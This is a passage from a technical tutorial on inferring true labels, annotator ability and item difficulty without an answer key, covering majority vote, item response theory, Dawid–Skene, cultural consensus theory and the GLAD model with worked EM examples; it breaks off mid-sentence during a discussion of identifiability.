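# Inferring True Labels, Annotator Ability and Item Difficulty Without an Answer Key: Item Response Models from GLAD to Human Feedback for AI

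## Scoring annotators when nobody has the answers

Statistical models of annotation use the votes of several fallible annotators to estimate the correct label for each item and how far to trust each annotator. An item is anything that needs a label, such as an image, a sentence pair or a pair of responses from an AI system. An annotator is a person or program that supplies labels, and a vote is the label one annotator gives to one item. These models are useful where votes are cheap and trusted answers are scarce. For example, researchers who build image classifiers buy votes from online workers, and companies that train language models pay people to judge which of two responses is better. Usually nobody has a complete list of correct answers to check the votes against.

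*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced one such model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). GLAD adds a third unknown, the difficulty of each item, to the true labels and annotator abilities, and estimates all three together. Whitehill and colleagues described it as an unsupervised (no known correct answers) version of the item response models that psychologists use to score tests.

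### What majority vote leaves out

Suppose five annotators, A to E, look at the same four photographs and write 1 if the person is smiling and 0 if not.

| Annotator | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Majority vote counts every vote equally and picks the label that most annotators gave. Here, the annotators split 4–1 on three of the four items and 3–2 on item 3, where A and B were in the minority.

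Suppose we know that A and B are right 90% of the time, that C, D and E are right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the true label of item 3 is 1, then A and B are right and the other three are wrong, which has probability 0.9² × 0.4³, or about 0.052. If the true label is 0, the same votes have probability 0.1² × 0.6³, or about 0.002. The votes are therefore 24 times as probable if the label is 1. If smiles and non-smiles are equally common, label 1 has a posterior probability (its probability given the votes) of 96%, so the majority's label, 0, is probably wrong.

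Over many items, majority vote among these five would find the true label 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking A alone. The best rule weights each vote by the annotator's log odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy, and then adds up the weighted votes. A vote from A then weighs 2.20 and a vote from C weighs 0.41, and accuracy rises to 92.7%. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, derived a rule of this form and noted that related formulas were already well known in the literature on pooling information. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, point out that equal weights are the special case in which all annotators are equally reliable.

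To calculate accuracies like the 90% and the 60%, we have to count each annotator's mistakes, which requires the true labels. Without an answer key, we have to infer those labels from the votes, and weighting the votes well requires knowing the accuracies.

Treating the majority's answers as the key doesn't solve this problem. All five annotators match the bottom row of the table on exactly three of the four items, so their scores are identical. But A and B agree with each other on all four items, while every other pair agrees on exactly two, the average for two people tossing coins. Two coin-tossers would agree on all four only one time in sixteen. Four items are far too few to support a conclusion, but the example shows that the usable information is in the pattern of who agrees with whom. Majority vote discards that pattern because it counts the votes on each item separately.

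Another option is to collect gold labels, which are trusted answers for some or all of the items, typically from experts. A project can score its annotators on those items and apply the scores to the rest. But experts cost money, and Han and colleagues describe the gold standards used for training as often biased and almost always noisy. A method that needs no gold labels would be valuable even if it were somewhat less accurate.

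### How test theory describes ability and difficulty

Psychologists had been modelling right and wrong answers for decades before anyone bought labels online. Item response theory, which they use to build and score examinations, treats each answer as a chance event whose probability depends on the person and on the question. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, also called the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model. With annotators in place of examinees, it gives the probability that annotator $i$ is right about item $j$ as

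$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the annotator's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. Both are measured on the same scale, and the probability of a correct label depends only on the difference between them. When ability equals difficulty, the annotator has an even chance of being right, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of being right by about 2.7.

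Plotted against ability, the probability traces an S-shaped curve for each item, and a harder item has the same curve moved to the right. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, set out the two standard extensions, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968. The two-parameter (2PL) model gives each item a discrimination $a_j$:

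$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Discrimination sets how steep the curve is. On an item with high discrimination, annotators just below the item's difficulty mostly fail and annotators just above it mostly succeed. On an item with low discrimination the curve is nearly flat, so a right answer reveals little about who gave it. The three-parameter (3PL) model adds a guessing floor $c_j$:

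$$P(\text{correct}) = c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

The floor is the chance that an annotator with very low ability answers correctly. It would be around 0.25 on a four-option multiple-choice question. The three curves below use illustrative values for the item parameters.

| Ability minus difficulty | 1PL | 2PL, $a$ = 2 | 3PL, $a$ = 2, $c$ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
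| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The top row matters more for labelling than for most examinations. A student who can't solve an algebra problem and guesses a number will almost certainly be wrong, so a probability near zero makes sense. But an annotator who can't tell whether a face is smiling has only two labels to choose from and should be right about half the time. The 1PL and 2PL formulas have no guessing floor, so they imply that a weak annotator facing a hard two-way choice is reliably wrong, which would make that annotator's labels as informative as those of someone reliably right.

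All of this ordinarily requires an answer key. In the usual procedure, described by Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012), the assessor marks each response right or wrong against the key, and these marks are the data for the analysis. Batchelder and Romney explain the dependence on a key using three tables, which record what each person answered, what the correct answers are, and whether each person was right. Any two of the tables determine the third. An examiner has the first two, but someone who has only collected votes has just the first.

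In principle, one can try every possible key, work out each annotator's accuracy under it, and keep the key that makes the observed votes most probable. The four photographs allow sixteen keys. If each annotator has a single accuracy for both labels, the key 1, 0, 1, 0 (the answers of A and B) makes the votes about nineteen times as probable as the majority's key does. The reverse key, 0, 1, 0, 1, fits equally well, with A and B always wrong, so any model of this kind needs a way to choose between a key and its reverse. The number of keys also grows quickly, and forty items allow more than a trillion. Batchelder and Romney considered this approach and conjectured that any exact method would face a similar combinatorial explosion. Two groups of researchers found more practical methods, one starting from medicine and the other from anthropology.

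### Dawid and Skene's error tables

Dawid and Skene (1979) started from patient records, in which different clinicians record the same patient's condition differently and the true condition is often unavailable (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*). Their best-known data came from five anaesthetists who used a four-point scale to rate 45 patients' fitness for an operation (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020, *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*).

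The Dawid–Skene model describes each annotator by a table of error rates. The rows are the possible true labels and the columns are the possible votes. The entry $\pi^{(i)}_{kl}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ votes $l$ when the true label is $k$, so each row adds up to one and the diagonal holds the probabilities of being right. The model also includes the prevalence $p_k$ of each class, meaning the share of items that truly belong to it. If $L_{ij}$ is the vote of annotator $i$ on item $j$, the probability of all the votes on that item is

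$$\sum_k p_k \prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{k\,L_{ij}}$$

For each possible true label, the formula multiplies the label's prevalence by the probability of each annotator's vote given that label. It then adds up the results, because the true label is unknown. Multiplying across annotators is valid only under conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's error carries no information about another's. Dawid and Skene fitted the error tables and the prevalences with the EM algorithm, an iterative procedure they called "slow but sure".

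With two classes, the table reduces to two numbers. Sensitivity is an annotator's accuracy on truly positive items, and specificity is their accuracy on truly negative ones.

| | Votes positive | Votes negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | sensitivity | 1 − sensitivity |
| Truly negative | 1 − specificity | specificity |

Sensitivity and specificity together can be much more informative than a single accuracy figure. Suppose two dentists look for decay in X-rays. The first flags anything doubtful and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65%. The second flags only clear cases and has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 95%. On an even mix of decayed and sound teeth, both are right 80% of the time. But a positive vote from the second dentist multiplies the odds of decay by 13 (0.65 divided by 0.05), while one from the first multiplies them by less than 3. Han and colleagues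 give the limiting case, an annotator with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity, who votes positive 40% of the time whatever the truth is. These votes carry no information, although a specificity of 60% might look respectable by itself.

The number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of classes. An error table has a row for each class, and each row has one fewer free number than there are classes, so a four-point scale needs twelve per annotator. Twenty labels from an annotator aren't enough to estimate twelve error rates well, especially for rare classes.

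A more basic limitation is that nothing in the table refers to the item. If two teeth are both decayed, the model gives an annotator the same error rates on a sharp X-ray as on a blurred one. Han and colleagues show exactly how the model relates to test theory. They start with a 3PL model in which each annotator has two abilities, one for positive items and one for negative items. Removing the guessing floor and giving every item the same discrimination and difficulty yields the two-class Dawid–Skene model. Dawid and Skene therefore removed the need for a key and described annotators in more detail than the Rasch model does, but their model has no counterpart to the item difficulty $b_j$.

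### Culture as an answer key

Anthropologists face the same circularity. A researcher asks villagers which illnesses are contagious, gets conflicting answers, and knows neither the accepted answer nor which villagers are well informed. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed estimating both from the answers, an approach that became known as cultural consensus theory.

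It rests on three assumptions: everyone answers with respect to one common key, answers are conditionally independent given that key, and each person has the same competence on every question, which means all the questions are equally hard. Competence $D_i$ is the probability that person $i$ knows the answer. A person who doesn't know guesses uniformly at random among the $L$ options. With five options and a competence of 0.7, the expected score is $0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76$.

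The method replaces the missing key with comparisons between people. Two people $i$ and $m$ both know the answer with probability $D_iD_m$, and then they match for certain. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability $1/L$. The expected proportion of matching answers is therefore

$$M_{im} = D_iD_m + \frac{1 - D_iD_m}{L}$$

which rearranges to

$$D_iD_m = \frac{L\,M_{im} - 1}{L - 1}$$

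The researcher can count everything on the right-hand side. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for either. But $N$ people form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs and have only $N$ competences, so with three or more people there are at least as many equations as unknowns. The equations won't all hold exactly because of sampling noise, so Romney and colleagues looked for the competences that minimized the sum of squared discrepancies.

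In the smiling example, annotators A and B match on every item, so the product of their competences is 1. Every other pair matches half the time, so every other product is 0. The only competences that fit are 1 for A and B and 0 for C, D and E. The inferred key is then 1, 0, 1, 0, which differs from the majority vote on item 3.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on real data with a known answer key. They gave 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, and estimated each student's competence from the 820 pairwise comparisons alone. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with competences computed from the key. Weighted by competence, the students' answers matched the key on 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, which most of the students thought was true.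 The method can't detect an error that most people share, because it infers knowledge from agreement.

A smaller trial gives a better comparison with majority vote. It ran the whole procedure on just four students from the same class, two strong and two weak, and got 37 of the 40 answers right. On the 30 questions where the students split 4–0 or 3–1, the method gave the same answers as the majority, all of them correct. Its entire gain came from the other ten questions, which were 2–2 ties that majority vote cannot settle. The method got seven of those right.

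These results are encouraging for such a simple model, but the test conditions favored it. The questions came from the middle range of difficulty in published norms, so the assumption that all items are equally hard was closer to the truth than it would be for an arbitrary set of photographs. Each question also had a single right answer for everybody. Romney and colleagues stated that the method suits shared beliefs and not personal preferences. They also offered a way to check whether shared knowledge is the only thing that makes people agree. If it is, a factor analysis of the agreement table should find one dominant factor with all its values positive. Among the 41 students, the leading factor was more than five times as large as the next.

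Batchelder and Romney then generalized the theory for yes-or-no questions. They gave each person a hit rate, the probability of answering "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and a false-alarm rate, the probability of answering "yes" when the correct answer is no. The hit rate is sensitivity and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity, so this is the two-class Dawid–Skene model, reached independently in anthropology. They kept the equal-difficulty assumption as a formal axiom, although they discussed items of unequal difficulty among the limitations.

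### Difficulty without a key, before 2009

By the late 1980s, test theory modeled item difficulty but needed an answer key, while the two methods that worked without a key treated items as equally hard, at least within a class. Models that accounted for item difficulty without a key appeared before GLAD. In 1996, Valen Johnson's analysis of essays graded by several raters allowed both the graders' accuracy and the items' difficulty to vary. In 2003, George Karabatsos and Batchelder extended the consensus model to estimate the answer key, each respondent's ability and guessing bias, and each question's difficulty from the responses alone.

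Both relied on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explores the plausible values of the unknowns by drawing a long chain of random samples. The early samples depend on where the chain started, so the analyst has to wait for it to settle. Each sample also has to include a value for every unknown. This is tolerable for a forty-question survey, but it was a serious obstacle on the computers of the time when each of a million images had its own difficulty.

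Whitehill and colleagues cite both papers and object to how much computation they require. They say that GLAD was, to their knowledge, the first model to estimate true labels, item difficulty and annotator expertise together "in an unsupervised and efficient manner". The claim depends on the word "efficient", because the 2003 model had already estimated all three without supervision. GLAD's new contributions were a simpler formula, with one number per annotator and one per item, and a fitting method that could handle the large datasets computer vision had begun to need.

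## How GLAD estimates labels, ability and difficulty together

GLAD has one number for each annotator, the ability $\alpha_i$, and one positive number for each item, $\beta_j$. If $Z_j$ is the true label of item $j$ (0 or 1) and $L_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s vote on it, the probability of a correct vote is

$$P(L_{ij} = Z_j) = \sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Rasch model, so the log odds of a correct vote are the product $\alpha_i\beta_j$. The item's difficulty is $1/\beta_j$, so a large $\beta_j$ means an easy item.

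| | Hard item, $\beta$ = 0.2 | $\beta$ = 1 | Easy item, $\beta$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = −1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| $\alpha$ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| $\alpha$ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

An annotator with zero ability has a 50% chance of being correct on every item, so their votes carry no information. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every annotator's chance of being correct approaches 50%, even an expert's. An annotator with negative ability is wrong more often than right, and does worst on the easiest items. Whitehill and colleagues call such annotators adversarial, but note that the cause may be a consistent misunderstanding, such as swapping the two labels. These annotators can tell the classes apart, so their votes are useful once reversed.

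In the Rasch model, difficulty shifts the curve sideways. Wullschleger and colleagues point out that in GLAD every curve passes through 0.5 at zero ability, and difficulty changes only the slope. Test theorists would call $\beta_j$ a discrimination parameter, because GLAD is the 2PL model with every $b_j$ set to zero. This form suits a choice between two labels, because a weak annotator facing a hard item has about a 50% chance of labeling it correctly.

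The product form makes anyone with positive ability more likely to be right than wrong on every item, so the model cannot represent a trick question that fools most competent people. In *Distributed Labeling of Massive Datasets*, a January 2009 talk on an earlier version of the model, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues listed "tricky" questions as future work and gave the plural of "octopus" as an example.

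The formula also depends only on whether a vote matches the true label, not on which label that is. As a result, an annotator's sensitivity on an item equals their specificity under GLAD, which Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*. GLAD would therefore give the two dentists in the earlier example much the same ability, although the Dawid–Skene model can separate them.

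### Expectation-maximization

The votes on one item have probability

$$\sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} p(z) \prod_i P(L_{ij} \mid Z_j = z, \alpha_i, \beta_j)$$

where $p(z)$ is the prior probability of label $z$. The goal is to find the abilities and difficulties that make all the observed votes as probable as possible. Taking logarithms normally breaks a product of this kind into separate terms, one per vote, but the sum over the two possible labels blocks that step. Each annotator's ability stays tangled up with everyone else's votes.

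Expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene had also used, gets around this by alternating between two easier problems. The E-step treats the current ability and difficulty estimates as correct and computes the probability of each true label. The M-step treats those probabilities as correct and improves the ability and difficulty estimates. As long as the M-step improves its objective, a full round never makes the observed votes less probable, so their probability rises until it levels off.

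### The E-step is a weighted vote

Suppose annotator $i$ votes 1 on item $j$. If the true label is 1, the vote is right, which has probability $\sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)$. If the true label is 0, the vote is wrong, which has probability $1 - \sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)$. The ratio of the two is $e^{\alpha_i\beta_j}$, so the vote adds $\alpha_i\beta_j$ to the log odds that the label is 1. A vote of 0 subtracts the same amount. The expression $2L_{ij} - 1$ is +1 for a vote of 1 and −1 for a vote of 0, and conditional independence means that the contributions simply add up:

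$$\ln\frac{P(Z_j = 1 \mid \text{votes})}{P(Z_j = 0 \mid \text{votes})} = \ln\frac{p(1)}{p(0)} + \beta_j\sum_i (2L_{ij} - 1)\,\alpha_i$$

The sum includes only the annotators who labelled the item, so annotators don't have to label every item. If an annotator's ability is negative, GLAD counts their vote for 1 as evidence for 0, so it needs no special rule for adversarial votes.

This is the log-odds weighting that beat majority vote in the example with annotators A to E, with $\alpha_i\beta_j$ as the log odds. No other rule makes fewer errors when voters are independent, their accuracies are known and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving this in 1982. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves the same result for combining the answers of language models. It adds that plain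 majority vote is optimal when all voters are equally accurate, as when one model answers the same question many times.

The word "optimal" in the GLAD paper's subtitle needs qualifying because the proof assumes that the labelers' accuracies are known. GLAD has to estimate them, without a record of the labelers' past right and wrong answers. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies are estimated, even from such a record, no single rule is best across all the accuracies the labelers might have.

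### The M-step compares two accuracies

Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability, from the latest E-step, that vote $L_{ij}$ is right. If the E-step puts the probability of label 1 at 0.73, a vote of 1 has $q = 0.73$ and a vote of 0 has $q = 0.27$. The M-step looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values that maximize the expected log-likelihood, meaning the log-likelihood averaged over the two possible labels of each item. Leaving out a term that contains neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$, it is

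$$Q = \sum_{ij}\Big[q_{ij}\ln\sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j) + (1 - q_{ij})\ln\big(1 - \sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)\big)\Big]$$

Each vote now has its own term, so the tangle has gone. The derivative of one term with respect to the product $\alpha_i\beta_j$ is $q_{ij}(1-\sigma) - (1-q_{ij})\sigma$, which simplifies to $q_{ij} - \sigma$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sum_j \big(q_{ij} - \sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)\big)\beta_j, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \beta_j} = \sum_i \big(q_{ij} - \sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)\big)\alpha_i$$

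Both gradients compare how often the votes seem to be right, given the current label probabilities, with the rate predicted from the current $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An annotator's estimated ability rises when their votes seem right more often than predicted, and an item's estimated difficulty falls when able annotators do better on it than predicted.

Setting the gradients of $Q$ to zero gives equations with no closed-form solution, so Whitehill and colleagues maximized $Q$ numerically with conjugate gradient, a standard method. They describe the result as a local maximum. With $\beta$ held fixed, $Q$ has a single peak in the abilities, but this isn't guaranteed for abilities and difficulties together, because the model multiplies them. Singer and colleagues built a related model that subtracts difficulty from ability, as Rasch did, and proved that its M-step always has exactly one solution.

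### One item by hand

For example, suppose an expert with ability 2 labels an item 1, and two weaker annotators, each with ability 0.5, label it 0. The two labels are equally likely before any votes, and $\beta = 1$.

In the E-step, the log odds of label 1 are $1 \times (2 - 0.5 - 0.5) = 1$, so its probability is 0.73 and the expert outweighs the majority. The probability would drop to 0.55 for a much harder item with $\beta = 0.2$, where the log odds are 0.2, and rise to 0.95 for an easier item with $\beta = 3$.

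For the M-step, return to $\beta = 1$ and compare the two accuracies for each vote.

| | Ability | Vote | $q$, from the E-step | $\sigma(\alpha\beta)$, predicted | Gradient for ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| Second annotator | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.62 | −0.35 |
| Third annotator | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.62 | −0.35 |

The gradient for $\beta$ is the sum of each gap multiplied by the annotator's ability: $2 \times (-0.15) + 0.5 \times (-0.35) + 0.5 \times (-0.35)$, or about −0.65. It is negative, so the votes lower the estimate of $\beta$ and raise the item's estimated difficulty.

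The estimate of $\beta$ falls because either the expert or both of the other annotators must be wrong. On an item with $\beta = 1$, annotators with these abilities should produce 2.13 correct votes out of three on average, but the label probabilities imply only 1.27. Lowering $\beta$ lowers the accuracy that the formula predicts for everyone, which narrows the gap. If all three had voted 1, the probability of label 1 would be 0.95, all three gaps would be positive, and the gradient for $\beta$ would be about +0.47, so the model would estimate the item to be easier.

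In this example, every ability gradient is negative too. Disagreement on one item could mean that the annotators are weak or that the item is hard, so the update lowers both the ability estimates and $\beta$. The votes on other items determine how much each falls. If the expert agrees with good annotators elsewhere, those votes keep the expert's ability estimate high, and the disagreement here mainly lowers this item's $\beta$.

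### Difficulty changes confidence, and labels only indirectly

Across the three values of $\beta$, the probability of label 1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, so label 1 was always the more probable label. For any item with two labels and equal prior odds, if the abilities are fixed, difficulty affects how certain the inferred label is but not which label is more probable. This is because $\beta_j$ is positive and multiplies the whole weighted sum, so it can't change the sign of that sum.

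The rule may not hold when the prior odds are unequal. If only one item in ten is truly positive, the prior log odds are about −2.2. At $\beta = 1$, the probability that the item is positive is then only 0.23 despite the expert's vote, but at $\beta = 3$ it rises to 0.69 and the expert's label wins. On a very hard item, the votes have little effect, so the estimated label is usually the more common class.

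With equal odds, difficulty affects the labels only through the ability estimates. The gradient for ability multiplies each gap by $\beta_j$, so items count unequally in an annotator's score. If an annotator with ability 1 gets an item wrong and the true label is certain, the mistake contributes −2.86 to the gradient on an easy item with $\beta = 3$, but −0.11 on a hard item with $\beta = 0.2$, about one twenty-sixth as much. A model without difficulty would treat the two mistakes alike, and would underrate an annotator who happened to get a batch of blurred photographs. GLAD should therefore help most when items vary a lot in difficulty and different annotators see different items, or when good and bad annotators differ mainly on the hard ones.

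Harder items also need more votes. Berend and Kontorovich bound the error rate of the optimal weighted vote from above and below, and both bounds depend on the sum over voters of $(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$ times the voter's log odds of being right. With GLAD's formula, that sum is roughly $\tfrac{1}{4}\beta_j^2\sum_i\alpha_i^2$ when $\beta_j$ is small. An item with half the $\beta_j$ therefore needs about four times as many annotators of the same ability to get the same guarantee.

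Whitehill and colleagues also proposed a version for more than two labels, in which all the wrong labels are equally likely. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that they did not test it in experiments, and that it is flawed because accuracy on an impossibly hard item still tends to 0.5, when a random guess among $K$ labels would be right only $1/K$ of the time. In the E-step, the weight of a vote becomes $\alpha_i\beta_j + \ln(K-1)$, so with ten labels an annotator with zero ability still gets a weight of 2.2. Difficulty can now also change which label wins. If the expert in the example picks one of ten labels and the two weaker annotators both pick another, the expert's label wins only when $\beta$ is above 2.2.

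The assumption that every wrong label is equally likely is often unrealistic. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) gives an example in which annotators who mislabel a cat always call it a deer.

### How the procedure gets started

EM needs starting values, and a natural choice is to treat all annotators as equally able. *python-glad*, a public implementation, starts every ability and every $\log\beta$ at 1. The first E-step is then a majority vote that also gives each possible label a probability. This starting point looks unpromising because scoring annotators against the majority's answers could not tell apart the five who labelled the smile photographs.

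The attached probabilities are enough to separate the annotators. To keep the arithmetic short, we fix $\beta$ at 1 for every photograph and update only the abilities, using Whitehill and colleagues' prior on ability. With all abilities equal to 1, the majority's label has a probability of 0.95 on the three items that split 4–1, but only 0.73 on item 3, which split 3–2. A and B disagreed with the majority on item 3, while C, D and E each disagreed on one of the more certain items. The expected number of correct votes is therefore 3.13 for A and B and 2.68 for the others, so the M-step raises the abilities of A and B and lowers those of C, D and E.

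| | Ability of A and B | Ability of C, D and E | Probability that item 3 is a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First E-step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Second E-step | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Third E-step | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| After settling | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

By the third round, the two annotators who always agree with each other have just overturned the majority on item 3. As their estimated abilities rise, their answer becomes more probable, which raises those estimates further. The same feedback would also favor two annotators who shared the same mistake.

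### Priors and known labels

Without a constraint, the feedback would push an annotator's estimated ability up without limit after just three votes that all appear correct. To prevent this, Whitehill and colleagues put a prior distribution on each parameter. Ability has a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior with mean 1 and variance 1. Because $\beta$ must be positive, they put the same prior on $\log\beta$.

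These priors are fairly optimistic. The median $\beta$ is about 2.7, and an annotator of average ability labels such an item correctly 94% of the time. The priors also allow for annotators who are wrong more often than right, since about 16% of the ability prior lies below zero. An analyst who trusts the annotators more can make negative abilities less probable.

Each prior adds a term to the gradient that pulls the estimate towards the prior's mean. For ability, the term is $-(\alpha_i - 1)$. For difficulty, the optimizer works with $\log\beta_j$, so it multiplies the gradient for $\beta_j$ by $\beta_j$ and then adds $-(\log\beta_j - 1)$. In the worked item, the votes contributed −0.65 at $\beta = 1$ and the prior contributes +1, so the net gradient is +0.35. With the abilities and label probabilities fixed, the gradient reaches zero at a $\beta$ of about 1.16. Disagreement has still made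 the item look harder, because an item with no votes would have a $\beta$ of about 2.7. But with only three votes, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

The priors also resolve two ambiguities. An answer key and its reverse fit the votes equally well if every ability changes sign, but a prior centred on an ability of 1 favours the key that makes most annotators right. The same prior fixes the scale, which the votes can't determine because doubling every ability and halving every $\beta$ leaves the vote probabilities unchanged.

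When gold labels are available, they anchor the estimates more firmly. Using one only requires setting the item's prior probability $p(z)$ very close to 1 for the known answer, which Whitehill and colleagues call clamping. The prior log odds then outweigh the votes in the E-step, so $q_{ij}$ is practically 1 for annotators who got the item right and practically 0 for those who got it wrong. The M-step scores annotators on these items as an ordinary test would, and the resulting ability estimates help infer the labels of items without gold labels.

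GLAD produces a single best estimate of each ability and difficulty, and a probability for each label. According to the January 2009 talk, computing the full range of plausible values was intractable. GLAD therefore treats the estimated abilities as exact when it computes label probabilities, so an annotator with ten votes gets the same weight as one with ten thousand if their estimates match. This will tend to make the probabilities too confident when there are few votes per annotator. Wullschleger and colleagues instead approximate a distribution over abilities and difficulties when they fit their models, although they also use single values when they estimate labels.

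### Running cost, machine annotators and what to label next

The E-step takes time proportional to the number of items plus the number of votes. The M-step repeatedly computes $Q$ and its gradients, and each computation takes time proportional to the total number of items, annotators and votes. Whitehill and colleagues fitted the model to a database of one million images in about ten minutes on a single core of a 2.8 GHz processor. The talk earlier that year reported about eight minutes for a million labels. Multiple processors can also share the computation.

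The formula does not require annotators to be human. Whitehill and colleagues note that an automatic classifier can also have its ability estimated from its votes, so a project could combine an existing smile detector with a few paid workers. However, the assumption of conditional independence needs watching. At $\beta = 1$, one vote from a classifier with ability 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Adding an exact copy of the classifier raises it to 0.98, although the copy adds no new evidence. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models used as annotators violate the assumption because they share training data. It can also be unclear what counts as one machine annotator. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that changing the wording, context or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points,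 so a model used with two different prompts may need a separate ability for each.

Whitehill and colleagues also suggested using the model during labelling to choose which items to send out next. The worked item shows why this could save money. At $\beta = 1$, a vote from a second expert would move its probability from 0.73 to either 0.95 or 0.27. A vote from another annotator with ability 0.5 would move it only to 0.82 or 0.62, so it couldn't change which label is more probable. If the item were very hard, with $\beta = 0.2$, even the second expert's vote would leave the probability at 0.65 or 0.45, and the money might be better spent on another item.

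The GLAD paper describes work in progress on rules for deciding whether to pay for another vote on an uncertain item or for more votes from an annotator whose ability is uncertain. Learning more about an annotator's ability refines the label probabilities of every item that person has already labelled.

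## What votes alone can determine, and how the choice of model matters

GLAD estimates labels, abilities and difficulties from votes, but votes alone can't determine all of them. Some changes to the parameters leave the probability of every possible set of votes unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the original values from the changed ones. Statisticians call such a model unidentified, and an analyst has to add an assumption to get a single answer.

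### Different parameters, same votes

GLAD fits the votes equally well if every true label is swapped and every ability changes sign. If an annotator had an 88% chance of correctly voting 1 on an item, the swap makes 0 the right answer and gives the annotator a 12% chance of choosing it, so the chance of a vote for 1 is still 88%. If one class is more common than the other, the two prevalences must also be swapped. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, point out that the same swap works for any table of accuracies unless the model restricts what the accuracies can be.

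| Model | Changes that leave the probability of every vote the same |
|---|---|
| GLAD | Swap the labels and reverse the sign of every $\alpha$ |
| GLAD | Multiply every $\alpha$ by $c$ and divide every $\beta$ by $c$ |
| Rasch | Swap the labels and reverse the sign of every $\theta$ and every $b$ |
| Rasch | Add the same constant to every $\theta$ and every $b$ |
| Two-class Dawid–Skene | Swap the labels, and replace each sensitivity with 1 − specificity and each specificity with 1 − sensitivity |

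Stretching or shifting the scale changes no label and no ranking, but it means that ability scores from different projects are not comparable. Comparisons can also fail within a project. If two teams label separate sets of items, each team has its own scale and its own possible label swap, and only the prior connects them. A batch of items that both teams label would fix this.

The label swap is much more serious because it makes every inferred label wrong. Wullschleger and colleagues note that in the Rasch model, the swap works only if the difficulties also change sign, so the hardest item becomes the easiest. In GLAD, the difficulties stay the same.

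Medical statisticians meet the same problem when they evaluate tests without a gold standard. With three laboratories, the two-class Dawid–Skene model has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and a prevalence. Three yes-or-no results can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data supply seven free numbers, just enough to match the unknowns. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* warns that this doesn't remove the "mirror images". It chooses between them by plausibility, since a sensitivity of 90% is far more believable than a false-positive rate of 90%.

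Crowdsourcing models build in that judgement at different points. GLAD puts it in the prior, which centres ability on 1. Wullschleger and colleagues centre their priors on zero, which favours neither version, so they rely on the starting point. They start with the majority's labels and give each annotator an initial ability of $2(\text{agreement} - 0.5)$, where agreement is the share of the annotator's votes that match the majority. This ranges from −1 for someone who never agrees to +1 for someone who always does. They argue that a swap would then probably require more than half the labels to be wrong.

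A starting point is less help to a sampler that explores the whole range of plausible values. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* describes how, under symmetric priors, the classes can change meaning partway through a run. Averages over such a run mix the two versions and describe neither. Han and colleagues, who use a sampler, avoid this by forbidding one of the versions. On the log-odds scale, they write each annotator's sensitivity as

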